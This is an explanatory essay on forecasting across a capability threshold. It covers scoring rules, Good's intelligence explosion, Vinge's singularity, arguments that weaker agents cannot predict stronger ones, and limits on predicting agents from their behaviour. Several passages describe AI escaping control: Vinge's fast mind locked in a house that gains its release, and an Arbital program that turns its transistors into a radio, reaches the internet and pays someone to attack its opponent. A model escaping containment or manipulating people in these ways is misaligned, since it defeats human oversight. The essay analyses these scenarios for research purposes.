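# Forecasting across a capability threshold: what can be known before transformative technology arrives

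## What is being forecast, by whom and across what threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, of a mind or of a technology, above which things happen that were impossible below it. Forecasting across a capability threshold means trying to predict, from below that level, what will happen above it. Most current writing on the problem concerns artificial intelligence, because machines more capable than people would cross an unusual threshold. But the problem is older than computers, and people faced it before powered flight and nuclear energy. People disagree about whether such forecasts can be any good, partly because they use the same words for different forecasts.

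### Two kinds of threshold

Flight and nuclear energy were technological thresholds. People after the first aeroplane were no cleverer than people before it, and they wanted much the same things. A forecaster in 1900 who was wrong about aviation knew too little about engines and wings, or misjudged what ordinary people would do with a new machine.

A threshold of mind is one beyond which agents are more capable than the forecaster. More facts may not help the forecaster predict these agents' decisions, because the forecaster may be unable to reproduce their reasoning. Where the threshold lies depends on the forecaster's own ability. A grandmaster's next move may baffle a beginner but be obvious to another grandmaster. The forecaster can be one person, a panel of experts, a market or a computer program, so anyone who calls an event unpredictable should specify which forecaster they mean.

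The two kinds can arrive together, because a machine that is more intelligent than its builders is itself a new technology and might invent others.

### Five things to forecast

Feasibility is whether the technology can exist, and physics may settle that long before anyone has a design. Timing also depends on money, effort and luck. A forecast about a more capable agent can concern the particular moves it will make or the outcome they produce, and the outcome can be predictable even when the moves are not. For example, a patient who knows no surgery cannot foresee a single cut but may still be right to expect to wake up without an appendix. Effects on society are a separate question because they depend on how millions of people respond.

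Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. The British statistician I. J. Good touched on all five in a few pages of *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling below the level of gifted humans. He guessed 1978 for the date. He expected medicine to make giant strides every month, and he foresaw overpopulation once disease had gone and unemployment once the machines had designed cheap robots. He declined to speculate on how the machines would communicate with one another, since they would suggest the method themselves. The date was wrong, but that does not count against his view about the ceiling.

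### Scoring a probability

Good gave his year "for what it is worth" and attached no probability to it, which makes the guess hard to grade. A probability forecast states how likely an event is, and other people can check many such forecasts against what happened. The usual measure is the one Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau proposed for forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*.

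Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, write the modern Brier score for a yes-or-no question as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 on them, while someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Superforecasters (people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments) average 0.086 on the ForecastBench benchmark, after an adjustment for question difficulty. Brier's own version adds the squared error on "rain" to the squared error on "no rain", so its scores are double the modern ones and run from 0 to 2.

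The squaring has a purpose. If the event's true probability is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster who reports a higher or lower number than they believe must expect a worse score. Absolute error lacks this property. Kučinskas and colleagues show that under absolute error, the best policy is to answer 0% or 100% unless the odds are even.

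Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Brier checked it on a series of 85 rain forecasts and found overconfidence at the top of the scale, where it rained only about half the time after the forecaster had put rain at 80% or higher. Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be wet. A worked example by Kolassa separates calibration from the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. In it, 30 of 64 forecasts came true and the average score was 0.199. Allowing for rounding, that score is 0.249 from the mix of outcomes alone, plus a penalty of 0.012 for imperfect calibration, minus a credit of 0.061 for telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

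These methods work best with repeated forecasts, and a threshold offers few of them. A single score of 0.81 is very little evidence that a forecaster is bad, since a perfectly calibrated one gets it on a tenth of all 90% forecasts. The Weather Bureau could take a base rate for rain from climate records, but a first crossing has no earlier crossings to count, only cases that somebody judges to be similar. Brier's formula also requires mutually exclusive and exhaustive categories, so somebody must list every possibility in advance. A forecaster who never thought of the outcome that occurs can at best have put some probability on "other". This is unawareness, which differs from considering an outcome and judging it unlikely.

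Ignorance needs separating from a kind of doubt that no amount of knowledge would cure. A coin that has already landed under someone's hand deserves 50% from everyone else in the room, and any of them could do better by lifting the hand. That is ignorance. The moment at which a particular radioactive atom decays is, on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, open until it happens. Uncertainty of that sort, which no forecaster could remove, however capable, is irreducible uncertainty; statisticians also call it aleatoric. It appears in the formula above as the p(1 − p) that is left over when p is the best probability any mind could give. (The 0.249 in Kolassa's example goes by the name of "uncertainty" too, but it is no such floor, because a better-informed forecaster could earn it back.)

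The Brier score does not distinguish ignorance from chance, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 both on a coin that has landed but is still covered and on an atom with an even chance of decaying. The difference matters a good deal when the threshold is one of intelligence. A chess grandmaster may already know the next move, in which case a beginner's uncertainty about it is ignorance, even if the beginner has no way to remedy it.

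### Von Neumann's remark and Good's explosion

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and the changes in how people live, which both seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers attribute the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam only paraphrases the conversation, gives no date for it and does not say which of them chose the word. He describes the cause as technological progress in general and does not mention a superhuman mind.

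In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it cannot be smoothly extended to that point from the surrounding values. On the next page, Ulam used a related term. He wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his views of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function past the region where its formula first holds. This way of forecasting politics had a mixed record. Ulam reported that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were correct. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and Ulam suspected this was because he relied too much on game theory.

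Good put a superhuman mind at the centre of his forecast. In his 1962 chapter, engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a little more. They educate the machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then develop explosively, meaning "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

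Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

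The argument shows that a machine better than people at everything would be better at machine design. It doesn't establish how fast machines would improve, because it leaves open how hard each further improvement would be compared with the one before. In the passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good nonetheless held it more probable than not that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century, and added that it would transform society in "an unimaginable way". He again declined to predict how later machines would work, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

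### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, developed Good's aside into a thesis about forecasting. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, begins with feasibility and timing. It describes four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge extrapolated that trend. An acquaintance had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he named dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence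 arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge next argued that progress would speed up once a greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and that this progress could include creating a still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy to animals. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because a species finds out whether a change is good by living or dying with it. Humans can ask "what if" and simulate the change in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would, he argued, lead to a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

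The analogy as stated is about speed, and speed alone would not make the future incomprehensible. Vinge saw this and distinguished faster minds from better ones. He called a mind of human quality that runs faster "weak superhumanity". Such a mind would still be formidable, since at a million times human speed it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner could come up with advice for them that would also lead to release. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living.

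This distinction matters a great deal for forecasting. Given enough time, human observers could in principle follow the work of a mind that was merely faster than theirs, much as historians follow a century of events. Extra time would not help if the mind were better than ours in the way that ours is better than a dog's. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly took the fast mind as its model, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. The dog example shows only that such gaps exist between some pairs of minds, and it is a further assumption that one could exist above the human level.

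Vinge also cited the experience of his fellow science fiction writers. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a post-human age, and by 1993 even interplanetary ones did. He had made the same complaint ten years earlier in the magazine *Omni*, in a piece that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its entry *Singularity*. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to delay progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. This is evidence about what a group of inventive people could imagine, which is weaker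 than evidence about what anyone could predict.

Vinge concluded from these steps that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence is a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This does not require anything to become infinite. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge explained that he had meant a "prediction horizon", a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the dictionary's entry *Singularity*, he distinguished his view from von Neumann's. Both had in mind a situation beyond knowing, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than humans. His threshold is therefore one of intelligence, whereas von Neumann's remark concerns one of technology. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected only more technical riches than people would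 ever properly absorb.

Vinge's dates can be tested separately from his thesis about predicting what lies beyond the threshold. If 2030 passes without the singularity, his forecast of timing will have failed, but the thesis will remain untested. In 1993 he allowed that the singularity might never come. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) ranked a future with no singularity as the second most likely, after one with a very abrupt singularity.

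Vinge has stated that thesis in both stronger and weaker forms. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point", but by 1998 he was also defending a milder version in which progress becomes "qualitatively less understandable". Even the 1993 essay describes some of what lies beyond the threshold, such as minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech.

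The strong version can be stated so that evidence could count against it. People living before greater-than-human intelligence exists would write down probabilities for events after it exists, using whatever models and tools they have. The questions would be limited to those whose answers depend on what the more capable minds do, so forecasters would get no credit for predicting sunrises and eclipses. If Vinge's claim is right, these forecasts will score no better than the guesses of someone with no relevant knowledge, whether the questions concern the minds' actions, the outcomes of those actions or the effects on society.

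## Why a weaker agent cannot predict a stronger agent's exact actions

The part of Vinge's claim with the best argument behind it concerns the moves of more capable minds, and that argument comes from chess.

### The Deep Blue argument

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its next move could play that move themselves in every position, and would therefore be as strong as Deep Blue. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always predict its moves.

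*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI reference website Arbital, states the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Engineers who want a program that plays better than they do must therefore approve it without knowing which moves it will make, because if they could foresee its every move unaided, it would be no stronger than they are.

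In chess, both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, so the weaker player's uncertainty comes from ignorance, not chance. A note to If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* makes the same argument using the modern engine Stockfish 17, and attributes the difference between the players to how many of the rules' consequences each has worked out. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the weaker one learns something about chess that was already true.

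The prediction has to cover every position Deep Blue might face, because someone who had memorised one of its games could recite its moves without being any good at chess.

Even playing as well as Deep Blue would not be enough to predict its exact moves, because a position may offer several equally good ones. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to mark the best move in millions of positions. When moves tied, they picked one arbitrarily, so even a perfect judge of chess could not have known which one they would pick.

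### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general proof about superintelligence. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argued that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a superintelligent system, even if they know its final goals. His proof has the following steps.

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
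2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
4. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 1 is only a definition, though it assumes that "smarter" has a clear meaning. Step 2 must suppose that the person can predict *every* decision, since otherwise the person could not match the superintelligence throughout. Refuting that supposition shows only that the person will fail to predict at least one decision, so the proof is compatible with a forecaster who gets nearly all of them right. Yampolskiy accepts this. He writes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists his paper under a longer title that refers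 to "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

A chess program can predict nearly half of a stronger program's moves and still lose almost every game to it. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict the moves of Stockfish 16. On 62,561 test positions, it chose Stockfish's move 48.66% of the time, although an average chess position has about 31 legal moves. When the network played its predicted moves in a tournament, it earned an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength based on results) of 1995, compared with 2689 for Stockfish. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated that far below Stockfish should score about 2% of the points against it.

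Ruoss and colleagues got higher accuracy from a different design. One of their smaller networks matched Stockfish's choice in 63% of test positions, and a network of the same size with more training had a tournament rating of 2025, compared with Stockfish's 2711. Even 63% accuracy is a poor basis for forecasting a whole plan, because a forecaster would get ten moves in a row right only about 1% of the time if the misses were independent.

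Step 3, from predicting a decision to being able to make it, leaves out the time and computation that prediction requires. A chess player can only use a correct prediction that arrives before the clock runs out. Arbital limits its claim about chess to prediction "without machine aid". Some such limit is necessary because, as a reader comments under the entry, people could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations by hand and so arrive at its exact moves. At one step a second, however, a person would take about 32 years to reproduce one second's work by a machine that does a billion steps a second. A forecaster with a copy of the program and a faster computer could have the answer before the original machine moved, provided that the program used no random numbers or that the forecaster had those too.

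The possibility of running a program by hand also complicates Vinge's comparison between a dog and a superhuman mind. A person could follow the program of a mind far better than their own and reach its decision without knowing why the decision was good, whereas a dog could never follow written instructions, however long it lived. People could therefore work out the exact actions of a mind that runs as a program if they had access to the program and enough time to run it. That may be impossible in practice, but for a different reason than the dog's inability to follow instructions.

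Step 4 treats intelligence as a single quantity. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, reports that Stockfish had a rating of 3652 on a list of chess engines in April 2026. To its authors' knowledge, no language model had then reached competition level by reasoning in words. Yet language models could write essays and computer programs, which Stockfish cannot do. The question of which is smarter has no useful answer, and only chess ability matters for predicting a chess move. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence beats people at everything. In that case, a person who predicted all its decisions in one domain would equal it only in that domain, which would not contradict the definition.

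An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter overall. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage about an AI that is less competent than a person but searches among options that people find hard to handle. Its strategies might surprise everyone and still be worse than a human's.

Step 5 is also too broad if it means that none of the superintelligence's decisions can be predicted. A chess player whose king is in check may have only one legal reply, and anyone who knows the rules can name it. People can also play some simple games perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, so a superintelligence can't be better at it. If the superintelligence's opponent threatens to complete a line and it can't win at once, it has to block, and the child can predict the square. But all nine opening moves lead to a draw with correct play, so the child can't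 predict where the superintelligence will start, even though they are equally good at the game.

### Three results that need no gap in intelligence

Three results from the theory of computation limit prediction, but the limits would be the same if the forecaster were more intelligent than the agent. The results therefore don't support Vinge's principle, though writers on the unpredictability of AI often cite them as if they did.

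Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour when run has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Someone with a perfect safety checker could take any harmless program, add an unsafe action at the end, and submit the result. The combined program reaches the unsafe action only if the original one stops, so the checker would be doing what Turing showed to be impossible.

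In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that people make reliable calculators despite having no general method to tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like one.

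They do think part of the worry survives. A highly intelligent system could probably run any program it liked, so they put the burden of proof on anyone who calls it predictable. CSER replies that designers could build the system so that it does not run arbitrary programs. In either case, Rice's theorem applies to every checker, so even a superintelligence could not decide what all programs do, including programs much less intelligent than itself.

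Stephen Wolfram argued that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out their state after a million steps without doing about as much work as the process itself. His examples include rows of cells that turn black or white according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The cells have no intelligence, and the obstacle to predicting them is the amount of work required. A forecaster who knows the rule and has a faster computer can therefore get the exact answer early. Irreducibility also does not rule out coarse-grained forecasts, which ignore the fine detail.

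The diagonal argument is about an agent that learns the forecast and does the opposite. Whichever way Alice tells Bob he will turn, he can turn the other way. Bob doesn't need to be clever to do this. Even a superintelligence could not correctly forecast the state of a lamp that receives the forecast and is wired to switch off if it is "on" and on if it is "off". But Alice can avoid this problem by hiding her forecast from Bob until he has turned. Scott Aaronson makes this point in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), and adds that Alice needs only "a bit more computational power" than Bob.

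Another version of the argument works even if the forecaster never reveals the prediction. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers deciders that answer yes or no within a time limit T, with silence counting as no. Suppose that a general method could work out any such decider's answer to any question, also within T. We can then number the deciders and the questions, and build a contrarian that uses the method to answer each question k with the opposite of decider k's answer to it. The contrarian also answers within T, so it is one of the numbered deciders. On the question with its own number, it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting.

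As Lloyd notes, some decisions remain predictable. The theorem applies to methods that must work for all deciders, and it gives no reason to think that a particular agent is hard to predict. It also allows a forecaster to succeed by using more computing time than the agent does.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to derive a limit on outside predictors from a limit on self-prediction. They argue that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation for certain before it deliberates. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the system would act safely, the system could run that algorithm on itself and cut its deliberation short, so they conclude that no such algorithm can exist. Their first premise is too strong when the question is whether a system will act safely. A person choosing between pasta and ratatouille (their example) may have to think before knowing which it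 will be, but can be sure beforehand of not choosing poison. A safety forecast only needs to rule out harmful choices in this way. They also grant that an outsider who knew enough about the person's brain could in principle predict the choice of dinner, so their argument is about predictors simpler than the agent.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

An observer cannot run an agent's program without having it. Often the observer has only a record of the agent's past behaviour and wants to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out exactly how much such a record can reveal, under some idealised assumptions.

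Bellot and colleagues describe the world with a structural causal model, in which a rule sets each variable's value based on other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, as when a drug holds a patient's blood pressure at a certain level. The agent has its own causal model, which may be wrong, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They call the agent "grounded" if its model gives the correct probabilities for the outcomes of each decision in the original environment. The observer knows those probabilities and the utility the agent is pursuing, but cannot see the agent's model.

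Now somebody fixes a variable Z at the value z. The observer can rule out a decision if every model that fits the record makes some other decision look better. To find out, the observer compares the worst that one decision could be with the best that the other could be. Let p(z) be how often Z had the value z in the original environment under a given decision, let p(c,z) be how often it did so in the context c that the agent now faces, and let m be the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the limits on the decision's expected utility in the new environment are

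worst case = m·p(c,z) / [p(c,z) + 1 − p(z)]

best case = [m·p(c,z) + 1 − p(z)] / [p(c,z) + 1 − p(z)].

The observer can rule out a decision if and only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. If no decision meets this condition, the record doesn't exclude any of them. To predict the agent's exact choice, the observer needs one decision whose worst case is better than the best case of every other decision.

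When there is no special context, both denominators are 1 and the limits simplify to m·p(z) and m·p(z) + 1 − p(z). Here 1 − p(z) is the share of cases in which Z had some other value, so nobody has seen what would have happened in them with Z at z. The lower limit assumes that all of these cases would have gone badly, and the upper limit assumes that they would all have gone well.

The paper's worked example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, Z, has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. All patients at level 1 do well under treatment 1, and half do well under treatment 0. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. It seems obvious that the AI will choose treatment 1.

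It is not, because the other 60% of patients have never been at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit everything in the record but give different results for those patients when Z is fixed at 1. In the first model, treatment 1 then works for 80% of all patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI that had learned the original environment perfectly could hold either model, and the two would lead it to opposite choices.

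| | Share known to do well at level 1 | Worst case with Z fixed at 1 | Best case with Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The AI's expected gain from choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 therefore lies between −0.4 and +0.8, compared with −1 to +1 without any record. The narrower range still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With more relevant experience, the observer could rule out treatment 0. If the results at level 1 stayed in the same proportions, this would require more than two thirds of patients to be naturally at that level.

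Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly off. It falls to −0.64 if the AI is pursuing a stand-in for health that agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. The record places no limit on the AI's preference if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to the measured one, or if the AI learns that something about Z will change but neither it nor the observer knows anything about how. Records from several environments help because they leave fewer cases unseen.

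These limits come from missing evidence, so a cleverer observer with the same record would do no better. The agent's competence helps, because the observer can infer its model only if the agent is grounded. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a related theorem in which an observer can learn more from more capable agents. When an agent pursues goals made of n consecutive sub-goals, the error in the model that an observer can extract from its behaviour shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many sub-goals would halve the error. This requires the agent to be competent in the real environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where it isn't, an observer can construct a false model of the environment that makes the same behaviour look competent.

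### How much of Vinge's principle holds

The Deep Blue argument holds for forecasts that give every move exactly, before the agent makes it. If a domain is too complex for perfect play, and an agent does better there than a forecaster can with every available tool, the forecaster cannot predict all the agent's moves in advance. Otherwise, the forecaster could play just as well by copying the predictions. Some of the wrong predictions must also be worse moves than the agent's, since a forecaster who only confused equally good moves could still match the agent's performance.

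A weaker agent can forecast outcomes without predicting a stronger agent's exact actions. For example, a chess beginner who can't guess Stockfish's next move can still be almost certain that Stockfish will win. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

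## What stays predictable about agents more capable than the forecaster

### One chess game, two forecasts

Vingean uncertainty combines doubt about an agent's next action with confidence about the outcome, and a single chess game shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a club player faces a chess engine rated 800 points higher, and that a spectator of the club player's own strength tries to forecast the game. Before each of the engine's moves, the spectator looks at the board and names the move they expect. They are right half the time. If the engine makes 40 moves and the misses are independent, the chance of naming all 40 correctly is

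0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³,

or about 1 in 10¹². A much better guesser would still usually fail. Someone who got 90% of the moves right would have 1 chance in 68 of getting the whole game, and for an even chance they would need to be right more than 98% of the time.

The spectator can also forecast the result. The Elo formula turns a rating difference D into an expected score, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

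expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With D = 800, this is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99, so the engine should score about 99 points in a hundred games. The spectator can work that out from the two ratings without looking at the board.

A spectator who expects a chess engine to win could not have derived that forecast from their guesses about its moves. Imagine another opponent that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that the spectator would give to the engine's moves. The spectator's predictions for any single move would be the same for both opponents, but the spectator should expect the random one to do far worse. If the engine plays a move that the spectator thought very unlikely, it has probably found something good that the spectator missed. If the random player makes the same move, it does so by chance, and the move is probably as bad as it looks.

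### What the chess forecast assumes

The figure of 0.99 assumes that the engine is trying to win. An equally strong engine set to lose would lose almost every game, and a stronger one would lose even more reliably. A forecaster who is wrong about the goal can therefore be very confident in the wrong result. The forecast also doesn't cover details irrelevant to the engine's goal, such as where the pieces stand at the end.

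Another assumption is that both sides keep to the rules. An entry titled *real is rich* lists other things a player could do in a real-world game, including bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them and switching pieces when they aren't looking. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The human could also unplug the computer. Chess ratings don't measure either side's skill at these tactics.

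In chess, the gap in skill between players has been measured over many past games, but the first agent to cross a capability threshold will have no such record. Even a large and well-measured gap doesn't help where success is impossible. For example, no chess engine can win with only a king. A forecaster who expects a superintelligence to reach its goal therefore also needs some reason to think the goal is reachable.

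### The exchange of 1998

Under these assumptions, the chess example contradicts the claim that nothing about a more capable agent is knowable. Several critics had already raised this objection with Vinge in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. Of the 34 people Hanson invited, 13 commented. Vinge replied to them, and members of a public mailing list then debated the subject for two weeks. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

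The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used the word "singularity" for three separate claims, which he called Verticality (progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (somebody creates minds far beyond the human level) and Unpredictability (nobody can know what follows). He thought it was a purely verbal question whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. A year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had pointed out that if the singularity is defined by unpredictability, it would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if everything else about it happened on schedule.

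Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even if the other two claims were true. He noted that it was a strong claim, since it meant that people knew little about the world after the singularity and could not find out more. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. That is a good reason to hope the claim is false, but it isn't evidence that it is.

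Vinge compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, a handicap people don't have. He argued that a mind that can reason abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to understand a more capable one in outline. He thought our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending abruptly. Damien Sullivan made a similar point about computers. One with 16 megabytes of memory can do far more than one with 4 kilobytes, but both differ in kind from a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe there was another such difference above the human level.

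These replies are better arguments about understanding than about forecasting, because a person who could follow a superhuman plan after years of explanation would still have failed to predict it.

Hal Finney, a regular on the mailing list, accepted the comparison with insects but argued that insects' behaviour embodies a model of the world, whether or not they understand anything. Butterflies avoid large animals as possible threats, and this works quite well for escaping people with nets. Ants, lice and cockroaches do well living alongside humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without understanding the rest.

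The comparison with insects offers only limited reassurance. Insects succeed because of natural selection over millions of years of living near large animals, during which those whose models were wrong died. People have had no such practice with superhuman minds. Insects also cope badly with what is new about humans, such as windscreens and insecticide.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the thesis, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view plausible. He described a creature whose conscious thought was not much deeper than a person's, but which had extraordinarily good intuition because so much went on below consciousness. People might follow its deliberations and still have no idea where its hunches came from. He was prepared to defend the milder claim that progress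 would become "qualitatively less understandable".

In *Singularity*, a message of 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that their real disagreement was now about speed. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would grant that the world might become very hard to envision over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Nine days later, in another message with the same title, Hanson complained that the concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little harsh, but the milder claim gives a forecaster very little to work with, because it implies that forecasts should get worse without indicating which ones or by how much.

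One exchange on the list concerned whether "horizon" would be a better word than "singularity". Michael Lorrey, quoted in den Otter's *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), argued that people would become more intelligent as they approached the singularity, so they would see further and never reach it. In *Singularity*, a message of 19 September, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity". "Horizon" sounded to him like earlier technological changes, which the human mind was flexible enough to absorb, and he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human. The word also suggests that the same person is still there afterwards. An embryo becomes a child, he wrote, but it would be strange to describe this as the embryo's horizon moving. He granted that "horizon" had the advantage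 of implying that change continues.

Even if an enhanced successor could easily follow the same events, that would not help a forecaster who is still below the threshold.

### Goals and designs

Bostrom also argued that because people will create the first superintelligences, they can influence what those minds value, and that the minds will have the technology to make the world match their values. He therefore proposed that forecasters ask which values many of the most influential people will hold at the time. Each plausible value defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever the value favours. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because events on a track towards an attractor would continue until they reached it. The method is appealing because it lets forecasters reason about people who live before the threshold instead of about alien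 minds.

The method depends on several assumptions. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give the superintelligence values that nobody intended. He also acknowledged that knowing the value might not help much in predicting the result, since it could be hard to calculate what a universe containing the most possible pleasure would physically look like. The method also requires the mind to keep its values and pursue one of them to the limit, instead of settling for enough or bargaining with other minds.

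One way to learn an agent's goal is to inspect its design. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that perhaps the most distinctive feature of AI is that people know its full algorithmic description, meaning its code. But the code of a modern neural network reveals less about its goals than Deep Blue's did. Engineers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets billions of numbers, and nobody writes the resulting goals into them. Watching the system behave doesn't fully make up for this, because, as Bellot and colleagues showed, even a complete record of an agent's past behaviour may not determine what it will choose in a new setting.

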